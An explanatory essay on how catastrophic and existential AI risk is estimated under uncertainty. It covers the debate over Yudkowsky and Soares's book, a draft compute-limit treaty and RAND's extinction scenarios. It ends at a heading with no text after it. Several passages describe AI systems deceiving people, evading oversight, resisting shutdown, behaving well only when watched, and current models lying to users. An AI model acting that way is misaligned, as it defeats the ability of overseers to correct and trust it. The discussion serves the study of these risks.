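# How the likelihood and status of catastrophic AI risks are characterised under uncertainty

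## What it means to call a risk possible, likely, speculative or hypothetical

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people cause, very large harm, such as mass death or the breakdown of social order. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces concern about this risk from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to present-day philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

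Some people think an AI catastrophe is almost certain if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others think such a catastrophe is imaginable but that nothing could cause it, or that the subject is too speculative to estimate a probability. Still others put the probability anywhere from well under 1% to above 95%. These people are often answering different questions, and they use the words "risk", "possible" and "hypothetical" differently.

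### Risk, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

In ordinary speech, a risk is a bad thing that may or may not happen. Technical writers use the word more narrowly, in at least five senses according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). It can mean the unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of the event (smoking is a health risk), the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. The fifth sense comes from decision theory, where a decision is "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when she does not. Someone who calls AI an existential risk and someone who replies that the risk is tiny may therefore not be contradicting each other, because the first is naming a possible event and the second is estimating its probability.

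Engineers also separate risk from hazard, the source of the danger. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies the distinction to AI by treating a model's capabilities as the hazard. The same knowledge of biology can help a medical researcher or someone building a weapon, and how much harm follows depends partly on the safeguards in place.

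Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. Other writers use different thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome.

Hurricane Katrina cost more than that second figure, so an event can count as catastrophic in one study and fall far short in another.

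Existential risk is a subset of catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the term only for outcomes that would end humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. A war that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Kasirzadeh also distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a very powerful system causes one abrupt and irreversible event. On the accumulative route, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions over years, until a further shock causes a collapse. The distinction affects what evidence is available, because people can already observe some early steps of the accumulative route, while the decisive route usually assumes a system that does not yet exist.

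### Four questions

Kaplan and Garrick break a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. Aven (2010) adds a further element, the background knowledge and assumptions on which the probability rests. That makes four questions about any harm:

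- Can it happen?
- How probable is it?
- How good is the evidence?
- How bad would it be?

Whether a catastrophe could happen, how bad it would be, how probable it is and how good the evidence is for that probability are separate questions. A large asteroid could certainly strike the Earth and cause immense damage, but astronomers have good evidence that the probability in any given century is very low. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen could also happen and cause immense damage, but nobody has comparable evidence about its probability. People who call a risk "speculative" are usually criticising the evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, call a risk speculative when we do not know whether its true probability is zero.

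### From conceivable to inevitable

A harm can be possible in several senses. It is conceivable if someone can describe it without contradiction, physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and realisable if people or machines could bring it about with means that exist or could be built. The atomic bomb went from conceivable to realisable within one lifetime. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, when no physicist could say whether such a weapon would work. The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 gave physicists a mechanism, and the first controlled chain reaction in 1942 brought the weapon within reach of engineers. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with it.

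Harms that people have already partly observed through precursor events, which are smaller incidents that share part of the causal path to the catastrophe, rank higher. Inevitable harms, which will happen whatever anyone does, rank highest. Few people call an AI catastrophe inevitable in that sense. The usual claim is that it would inevitably follow from some step that humanity could still decline to take, such as building superintelligence.

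An impossible event has a probability of zero and an inevitable one has a probability of one, but knowing only that an event is possible does not establish its probability. Nobody can infer the probability of nuclear war, for example, from the fact that it has been possible for decades. Safety engineers distinguish possibility from likelihood when they write scenarios. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines the worst-case scenario as the most serious one that is physically possible, whereas its reference scenario represents accidents that analysts consider likely.

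Strictly, a "hypothetical" harm is one that nobody has observed, and it may be likely or unlikely. Before carmakers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, widespread injury from airbags was hypothetical. Engineers had run crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, but airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. It is also hypothetical that all the air in a room might gather in one corner, but this is so improbable that everyone rightly ignores it.

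People often call a risk "hypothetical" because it has not been observed, then treat it as improbable and therefore not worth acting on. Chin reports one proposal to spend resources on the risks of more limited software "instead of hypothetical risks of superintelligence". The proposal may be right, but calling the risks hypothetical does not justify it, since an unobserved harm may still be probable, and even an improbable one may be bad enough to deserve attention.

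Still, the absence of a harm is evidence, and Kaplan and Garrick point out that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can show how strong that evidence is. If a harm could have occurred in each of the past ten years at a true rate of 50% a year, the chance of seeing none would be about one in a thousand, so ten years without the harm nearly rule out that rate. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 90%, so the same record is hardly evidence against that rate. Only years in which the danger existed count, so decades without superintelligence are weak evidence about what superintelligence would do.

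### What a probability means for an event that has never happened

People who give a probability of an AI catastrophe are stating a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly they believe it will happen. They have no record of repeated trials from which to calculate one. Kaplan and Garrick give such numbers a common meaning by imagining a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, from which you draw one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or less. If you say that your horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, you are reporting the same degree of confidence, although the race will happen only once.

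Official reports sometimes define words such as "likely" as set ranges of probability, but a clearly stated probability can still be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Nobody can check calibration on human extinction, because it can happen at most once and no one would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is the nearest substitute, but it is uncertain how far skill at those questions carries over to extinction.

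People who want a better-supported estimate of a risk look for a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new event is. An engineer can take the failure rate of a familiar valve from its service record. For a new type of valve, she must choose between the records of all valves, newly introduced valves, and valves made from the same material, which may give different rates. The choice matters far more for AI. No past technology has ended humanity, but many species have died out after meeting a more capable competitor. These records don't establish whether superintelligence belongs in either class.

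### The horizon and the condition

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes risk in its simplest form as the probability that a system fails "in a given time frame". Without the time frame, the number loses most of its meaning. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but Anna means within a decade and Ben means within a century. If the danger is the same every year, Anna's yearly probability is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, while Ben's is about 0.1%, a tenth of hers. Over a century, Anna's rate would give a total probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

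The constant rate is a simplification, since Anna may think the danger will peak when superintelligence arrives and fall away if humanity survives. But she and Ben could both be right about their 10% only if all of the century's danger fell in its first decade. Otherwise they disagree, even though they give the same number.

The expert survey shows how much a headline figure can depend on the time horizon and the threshold for catastrophe. Its participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A 10% probability over five years is about 2.1% a year at a constant rate, twice Anna's figure. But the survey counts events far smaller than extinction as catastrophic, so its percentages aren't comparable with estimates of existential risk.

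Conditions cause as much confusion as time horizons. A conditional estimate gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose Carla sees a 20% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. If no AI catastrophe could happen without superintelligence, her overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If weaker systems carried a 5% probability of catastrophe in the other 80% of cases, she would add 0.8 × 0.05, for a total of 14%.

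Carla can quote 50% or 10% without changing her mind. A government deciding whether to permit superintelligence needs the 50% figure, because granting permission would fulfil the condition on which that figure depends. Someone planning for the whole century needs the 10% figure. People often state their p(doom), an informal term for a person's subjective probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, without giving a time horizon or a condition.

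### When the evidence will not support one number

Two people may both estimate a probability at 10% on very different grounds. One has studied a long record, while the other has picked a value near the middle of a wide range she cannot narrow. Imprecise probabilities show this difference by giving a range instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates them with an urn of ninety marbles, a problem that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. Thirty marbles are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is therefore exactly 1/3, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

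A person who insists on a single number for blue will probably choose 1/3, the same as for red. Yet many experimental subjects prefer to bet on red, where they know the odds. Some philosophers defend this preference because giving blue a precise number goes beyond the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick argue, by contrast, that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". A range shows ignorance more openly, but it can leave a decision open. If the probability of a disaster lies somewhere between 0.1% and 30%, the two ends may justify quite different policies.

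Sometimes even a range of probabilities is unjustified. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel are an example of not knowing how a system works. Most of them left out competition from low-cost airlines, so refining their numbers would not have helped much. Twenty years after the tunnel opened, it still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted.

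With AI, analysts can disagree about the model, the probabilities and the list of outcomes at once. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this idea to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. Whether such an outcome is plausible depends on how several enabling capabilities would interact, and the theory of those interactions is underdeveloped. The paper concludes that governance cannot rest on probabilistic assessment alone. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly advises governments not to base their policies on a single forecast of progress to 2030.

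Kaplan and Garrick offer a partial solution to the problem of unforeseen scenarios. An analyst can add an "other" category to the list of scenarios and ask what probability the evidence supports for everything she has not thought of. This keeps her from accidentally giving the unknown a probability of zero, but it does not give her a way to choose the right number.

### Expected loss and precaution

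The standard way of combining probability with severity is expected loss:

expected loss = probability × harm

In an example from Kasirzadeh, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. Engineers commonly use a probability per year, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, which gives an expected loss in euros per year. The same formula explains why some people want action on catastrophes they consider improbable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths.

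Kaplan and Garrick object that multiplying probability by damage equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They would keep the probability and the damage side by side. The formula also rules out a common kind of caution, accepting more expected deaths in order to avoid a mass accident. A 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die has half the expected deaths of a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies, so under the formula it is a mistake to choose the latter. A more practical weakness for AI is that multiplying does not reduce uncertainty about the probability. If all one can say is that the probability of extinction lies between zero and 1%, the expected toll lies anywhere between zero and eighty million.

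The precautionary principle addresses decisions that cannot wait for better evidence. Under its weak form, authorities may, and often should, take protective measures when there is scientific reason to suspect a danger but no conclusive proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this form in the 1992 Rio Declaration and in European Union law. If mechanics suspect a serious engine defect, for example, delaying a sound aircraft is a much smaller error than flying a faulty one. A strong form shifts the burden of proof, so that nobody may go ahead with a potentially catastrophic activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

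The weak form of the precautionary principle is easier to defend but leaves much open, including how much the measures may cost. The strong form gives a definite answer but can forbid too much, since hardly anyone can prove that a new technology is safe. Kaplan and Garrick's argument about nuclear reactors also counts against the strong form, because the alternatives to building a reactor, including doing nothing, carry their own risks and need the same analysis. A defender can reply that extinction is a special case because nobody recovers from it. This reply is strongest when the harm is realisable. If the harm is merely conceivable, the strong form would let anyone halt any technology by describing a frightening enough outcome, whereas the weak form first requires scientific grounds for suspecting the harm.

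## The claim that extinction is nearly certain if superintelligence is built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence, in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. MIRI (2024) had already used the same sentence as the title in a briefing on extinction risk, where it called superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" rather than a national weapon.

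The argument has five main premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design them part by part.
2. Training does not fix the goals that a system ends up with.
3. Nearly all goals, if a far more capable agent pursued them, would leave no room for humans.
4. Humans would lose the conflict that followed.
5. Humanity would get no second try.

### What the premises rest on

Hardly anyone disputes that developers grow AI systems. Engineers write a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well in training. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the same case, quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton comparing the engineers' role to "designing the principle of evolution". Engineers can look at every weight, but they can seldom tell from the weights why a system gave a particular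 answer, and they cannot write a goal into them by hand. These are empirical claims about present methods, and better tools for reading and editing the weights could make them false.

The claim that training does not determine a system's goals is also empirical, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has trained a superintelligence. MIRI's best-known analogy is natural selection, which shaped human brains by a single standard, success in passing on genes. It produced people with cravings for sugar and fat that once led to good nutrition and now lead to junk food. A selection process can therefore produce a mind whose goals matched the standard only in its original environment.

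Selective breeding is a more hopeful analogy. People bred dogs to be friendly and mostly succeeded, because they could see how each litter turned out and choose which dogs to breed next. But breeders have never had to do this with an animal more intelligent than themselves, as the developers of a superintelligence would.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the argument can be made without appealing to evolution. He reasons that training rewards success, and a system can succeed through a jumble of internal drives that happen to balance during training. Developers then patch the symptoms, so a safeguard that works in English may fail when the user switches to Portuguese. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current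 models exploit unintended shortcuts and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. This is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably set a system's goals, but much weaker evidence about how far a superintelligence's goals would stray from what its developers intended.

The premise about nearly all goals is mostly conceptual. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve in the long run, it will usually do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal. Humans use resources and might well switch an AI system off and rewrite its goal, so the system could have reason to remove them without hating them. MIRI points to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about chess but plays relentlessly to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it.

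The words "nearly all" are harder to defend, because what matters is which goals training tends to produce, and we can't determine that by counting the possible goals. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life. That may be so, but most possible arrangements of steel and rubber are not working cars, and factories still produce cars because nobody picks the arrangement at random.

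Humans would almost by definition lose a conflict with a superintelligence, since it would be the better strategist. As empirical support, MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. But war demands more than Go does, and some critics argue that physical and social obstacles would stop even a very clever machine.

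The last premise is that there is no second try. Conceptually, no one can dispute this, because humanity could not learn from a mistake that made it extinct. The empirical question is whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to a system that could take over. Bensinger compares AI to a general whose ruler gives him one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but tests of the general's loyalty from when a coup was hopeless are a poor guide to what he will do once it would succeed. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds this obvious but admits to having little more to offer a sceptic than "a brute difference in intuition".

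### What is inevitable and what is not

Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen if someone built superintelligence, not that anyone will. They ask for a worldwide halt because they think people can still decide against building it. Their claim also depends on the method used. As Scher and colleagues quote it, extinction follows if developers build superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris notes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) that Yudkowsky and Soares often state this caveat in the text, though the title omits it.

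MIRI's research leaders add another condition to their own estimate, putting the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Suppose Dana thinks that a superintelligence built by present methods would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, and that governments have a 40% chance of preventing one. If someone will certainly build it unless governments act, and nothing else about AI threatens extinction, her overall probability of extinction is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of survival even if she agrees with the whole book.

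Yudkowsky has sounded more fatalistic than this. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. That comes close to an unconditional forecast of doom. The book's call for a halt would be pointless if its authors believed that forecast without reservation.

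Believing that superintelligence is inevitable is different from believing that extinction is nearly certain if it is built, and many people who hold the first belief expect no catastrophe. People who think superintelligence is inevitable but survivable will want careful people to build it first, while those who think it is inevitable and lethal have no policy left to recommend. The belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, because each competitor who joins the race on the assumption that it would go on without them makes it harder to stop. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined for this reason.

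In a November 2026 post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, asked the industry to question the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that people can only decide how to make it safe. Common Dreams reported that he also wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humans might lose control of systems that improve themselves. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post but noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should require it to.

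### From "no guarantee" to near certainty

The claims about training give good reason to think that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence will have good goals. But the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a 1% chance of disaster as well as a 99% chance. To justify near certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that very few of the goals a superintelligence could have are good, and that developers have almost no way to make training produce them.

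Someone who tries a few random combinations on a safe with a million possible ones will almost certainly fail to open it. A locksmith who can feel the mechanism move may have a good chance with the same safe. The number of wrong combinations hasn't changed, but the locksmith gets information about how close he is. The disagreement about near certainty is largely about whether AI developers are more like the locksmith. They get a kind of feedback, because they can observe a system's behaviour and train it again. MIRI replies that this feedback is about behaviour and not goals, and that a capable system may behave well because it knows it is being observed.

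MIRI is right that ignorance does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Someone who cannot predict the winning lottery number should still expect to lose. But this only rebuts the argument that the chance of extinction is 50% because we don't know what will happen. It doesn't lower the chances of people who use skill to reach a good outcome, as a locksmith does to open a lock, rather than guessing.

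In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain their premises. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she wrote that they set out to show that current techniques must fail, which is a much higher bar than showing that those techniques might fail. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he was still not persuaded of the thesis because the book leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial.

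One such counterargument is that researchers may have time to work with near-human AI before superintelligence arrives. A commenter on *The Problem* estimated that three years of such work would make a takeover about a third as likely, which would reduce MIRI's 90% to 30%. Someone who gave even odds of getting those three years would then put the risk at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. The factor of three is one person's guess, and MIRI would reject it. Still, one open question of this size is enough to bring the total well below near certainty, and an estimate above 90% requires confidence that none of the hopeful possibilities would help much.

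The blogger Nostream, who puts the probability at 10–20%, argues that any one of several departures from the book's story would be enough to lower the estimate. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the fair reply that preventing one sequence of events does not make the world safe if other sequences lead to the same outcome. There is a similar dispute about estimates that multiply the probabilities of several premises.

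Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book contains no theory that data could refute. They have an interest in the matter, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is too strong, because the claim that developers cannot control what training produces has consequences that anyone can check, and many models do misbehave in ways their developers tried to prevent. But a person who puts the risk at 10% expects the same misbehaviour as one who puts it at 95%, so seeing it hardly helps anyone choose between the two estimates.

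Bensinger may also be inconsistent in counting the strange behaviour of present models in the book's favour while giving little weight to the fact that they usually serve their users well. Under Bayes' theorem, if bad behaviour raises the probability of catastrophe, its absence must lower that probability, though perhaps by much less.

### MacAskill's objection and MIRI's answers

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critical review of the book, but he still takes the danger seriously. In his answer to Bensinger, he gives 1–40% as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover, and says he has put it at 1–10% himself. His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could put huge amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. Humans would first align or control a system somewhat below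 human level, then work with that system to align or control the next, more capable one, and so on, so that unaided humans would never have to align a superintelligence.

Bensinger doubts that AI helpers would contribute much to the research. A system too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably too weak to do the work. A stronger one may be confidently wrong, or may recognise that an honest answer is against its interests. He also thinks a slower approach improves the odds very little, comparing it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The disaster story in the book assumes that AI stalls for a while at around the human level, so the book's argument does not rely on a sudden leap.

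Bensinger also has some evidence against counting on smooth progress. Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of a gradual transition, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30% in 2018. In 2022 he said that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost the bet. These figures are a good reason not to rely entirely on a gradual transition, but they don't support the part of Bensinger's case that MacAskill disputes, which is that a gradual transition would end in extinction.

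MacAskill replies that if today's alignment work is relevant but insufficient, as Bensinger says, someone has to explain how they can be so sure that it is insufficient. The work includes whatever future AI systems contribute and any extra time people gain by keeping those systems under control. A commenter asks in return how anyone could be sure that the work will be sufficient, but someone who puts the risk at 20% isn't sure that it will be sufficient or that it won't. The commenter's question makes more sense as a demand for proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. A government could accept that demand and ban superintelligence without believing that extinction is nearly certain.

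Bensinger later conceded, in a conversation with Shlegeris, that he had probably misread MacAskill's views. He added that agreement on slowing down, monitoring computing power and involving governments mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris replied that the authors had chosen to make a much stronger claim central to their book, and that reviewers could reasonably respond to it.

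Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, explains the book's title partly as a matter of strategy. Moderates in the field think cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedging and will respond to plain speech. The title isn't only marketing, though, because each side also sincerely believes what it says.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any position on the risk, and he doesn't settle on a probability. He read the book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He had just joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded that September. He says he joined because he did not know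 how worried he ought to be.

Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that first occur to people, the next holds the standard rejoinders, and so on. In a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. MIRI's rejoinder to this is the one about Stockfish. Gowers now places the arguments he used then in or just above the bottom layer. He asks readers to have an answer to such rejoinders before they dismiss the risk, but does not ask them to accept the rejoinders.

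His reason for acting does not depend on how high the risk is. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the risk falls from 90% to 89.9% or from 5% to 4.9%. But the calculation requires an estimate of the reduction, which nobody knows how to measure.

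### The proposed agreement, and the case for it at 10%

In a 2024 briefing, MIRI called for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and, as a first step, an "off-switch" that would let governments shut development down once they had the political will. Scher and colleagues have since drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. The limit would be measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

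| Size of training run | Rule under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the agreement's upper limit. People could go on using existing systems but could not train new ones on that scale. Because better algorithms can make up for less computation, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to take part and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

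The draft has to cover every country because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. This is a problem for purely national measures, such as the bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

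Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They also list the drawbacks of an agreement: the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some paths to authoritarian rule would open. The halt could last for decades. If the risk of extinction is 95%, these drawbacks hardly matter, because nearly every alternative ends with everyone dead.

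Scher and colleagues argue that the halt would still be right if the chance of extinction were 10%. Societies routinely take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, as in the nuclear industry. That chance means 800 million expected deaths. By that measure, the case for drastic action is about a tenth as strong as it would be if extinction were certain, but still very strong.

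The choice between a halt and other measures depends more on how likely extinction is. MacAskill recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which governments and researchers take many smaller steps that each help a little. He fears that campaigning for a halt could distract from these steps or persuade people that the cause is hopeless. He also warns that a badly designed halt could let slower developers catch up, so more developers would be racing when it ended.

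Whether it is better to campaign for a halt or pursue smaller measures can depend on how high the risk is, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that smaller measures would halve a 10% risk to 5%, that a halt would cut it to 1%, and that a campaign for a halt has a one-in-ten chance of success. If people campaign for the halt and neglect everything else, the risk is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%, which is much worse than the 5% from smaller measures. But if the risk starts at 95% and smaller measures could reduce it only to 90%, the same campaign would leave it at 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 95%, or 85.6%, so the campaign would be the better choice.

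Bensinger denies that people have to choose, because he thinks work on monitoring computing power does not seriously hinder other safety work. If he is right, people could pursue both in the 10% case, and the risk would be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%, or 4.6%, slightly lower than with smaller measures alone. At 10%, the argument for the agreement therefore depends on whether the two efforts compete and whether a reduction of that size outweighs the drawbacks of a halt.

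If extinction is less likely than the book claims, the case for preparing a halt weakens less than the case for imposing one now. Chip tracking and agreed methods of inspection take years to set up, and they would be useful if evidence of danger grew. MacAskill criticises the book but expects the option of slowing AI down later to be "extremely valuable".

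## The claim that extinction by AI can be imagined but not brought about

Many people who worry about AI's other dangers accept that extinction by AI is conceivable but think it could never happen. Some think killing every human is too hard for any attacker, and others think nobody will build a machine clever enough to do it. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

The policy research organisation RAND examined the first in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in May 2025.

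### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, carried out the study with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or the climate to kill everyone. They examined only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

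They also counted only the death of the whole species, which is a very strict standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The hypothesis held up for nuclear war. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the result would be cataclysmic, but Vermeer's team expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

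The team could not determine whether extinction by pathogen was likely and could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them or kill them by other means.

Climate manipulation came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and added that AI's role in it was unclear. The result is therefore more about the gases than about AI.

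In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

It would fail if it lacked any of them. The last is easy to overlook. Data centres need electricity, and an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would probably shut down before it could kill the survivors, so it would also need capable robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

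Today's AI systems fall well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that they cannot cause humanity to lose control, and says they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to bring about.

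Some of the obstacles RAND found are physical, such as the number of warheads in existence, and don't depend on the attacker's ability. Others, such as the need to deceive people for years, shrink as the attacker becomes more capable. The finding on nuclear war rests largely on physical limits, so it would apply even to a superintelligence, as long as nobody built a much larger arsenal. The obstacles to a deliberate pandemic depend more on the attacker's skill, so they offer less reassurance about future systems.

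The requirement that an AI must aim at extinction is the most doubtful of the four requirements. MIRI argues that an AI could remove humans as a step towards some other goal, in which case it would acquire that aim along the way. It might also kill people without aiming at their deaths, as builders who drain a marsh kill the frogs in it. RAND's scenarios cannot test that possibility because each of them involves a plan to kill everyone.

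*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. One commenter answered that the critics should name a method RAND had missed. That is reasonable to ask of anyone who says that extinction is realisable. But RAND has the heavier burden of proof. One workable scenario would refute its hypothesis, and showing that other scenarios fail would not prove it, because there might be a workable one that nobody has thought of.

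An attacker could also combine methods. The RAND report itself points out that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres, and that a small remnant of humanity might die in the next natural disaster.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

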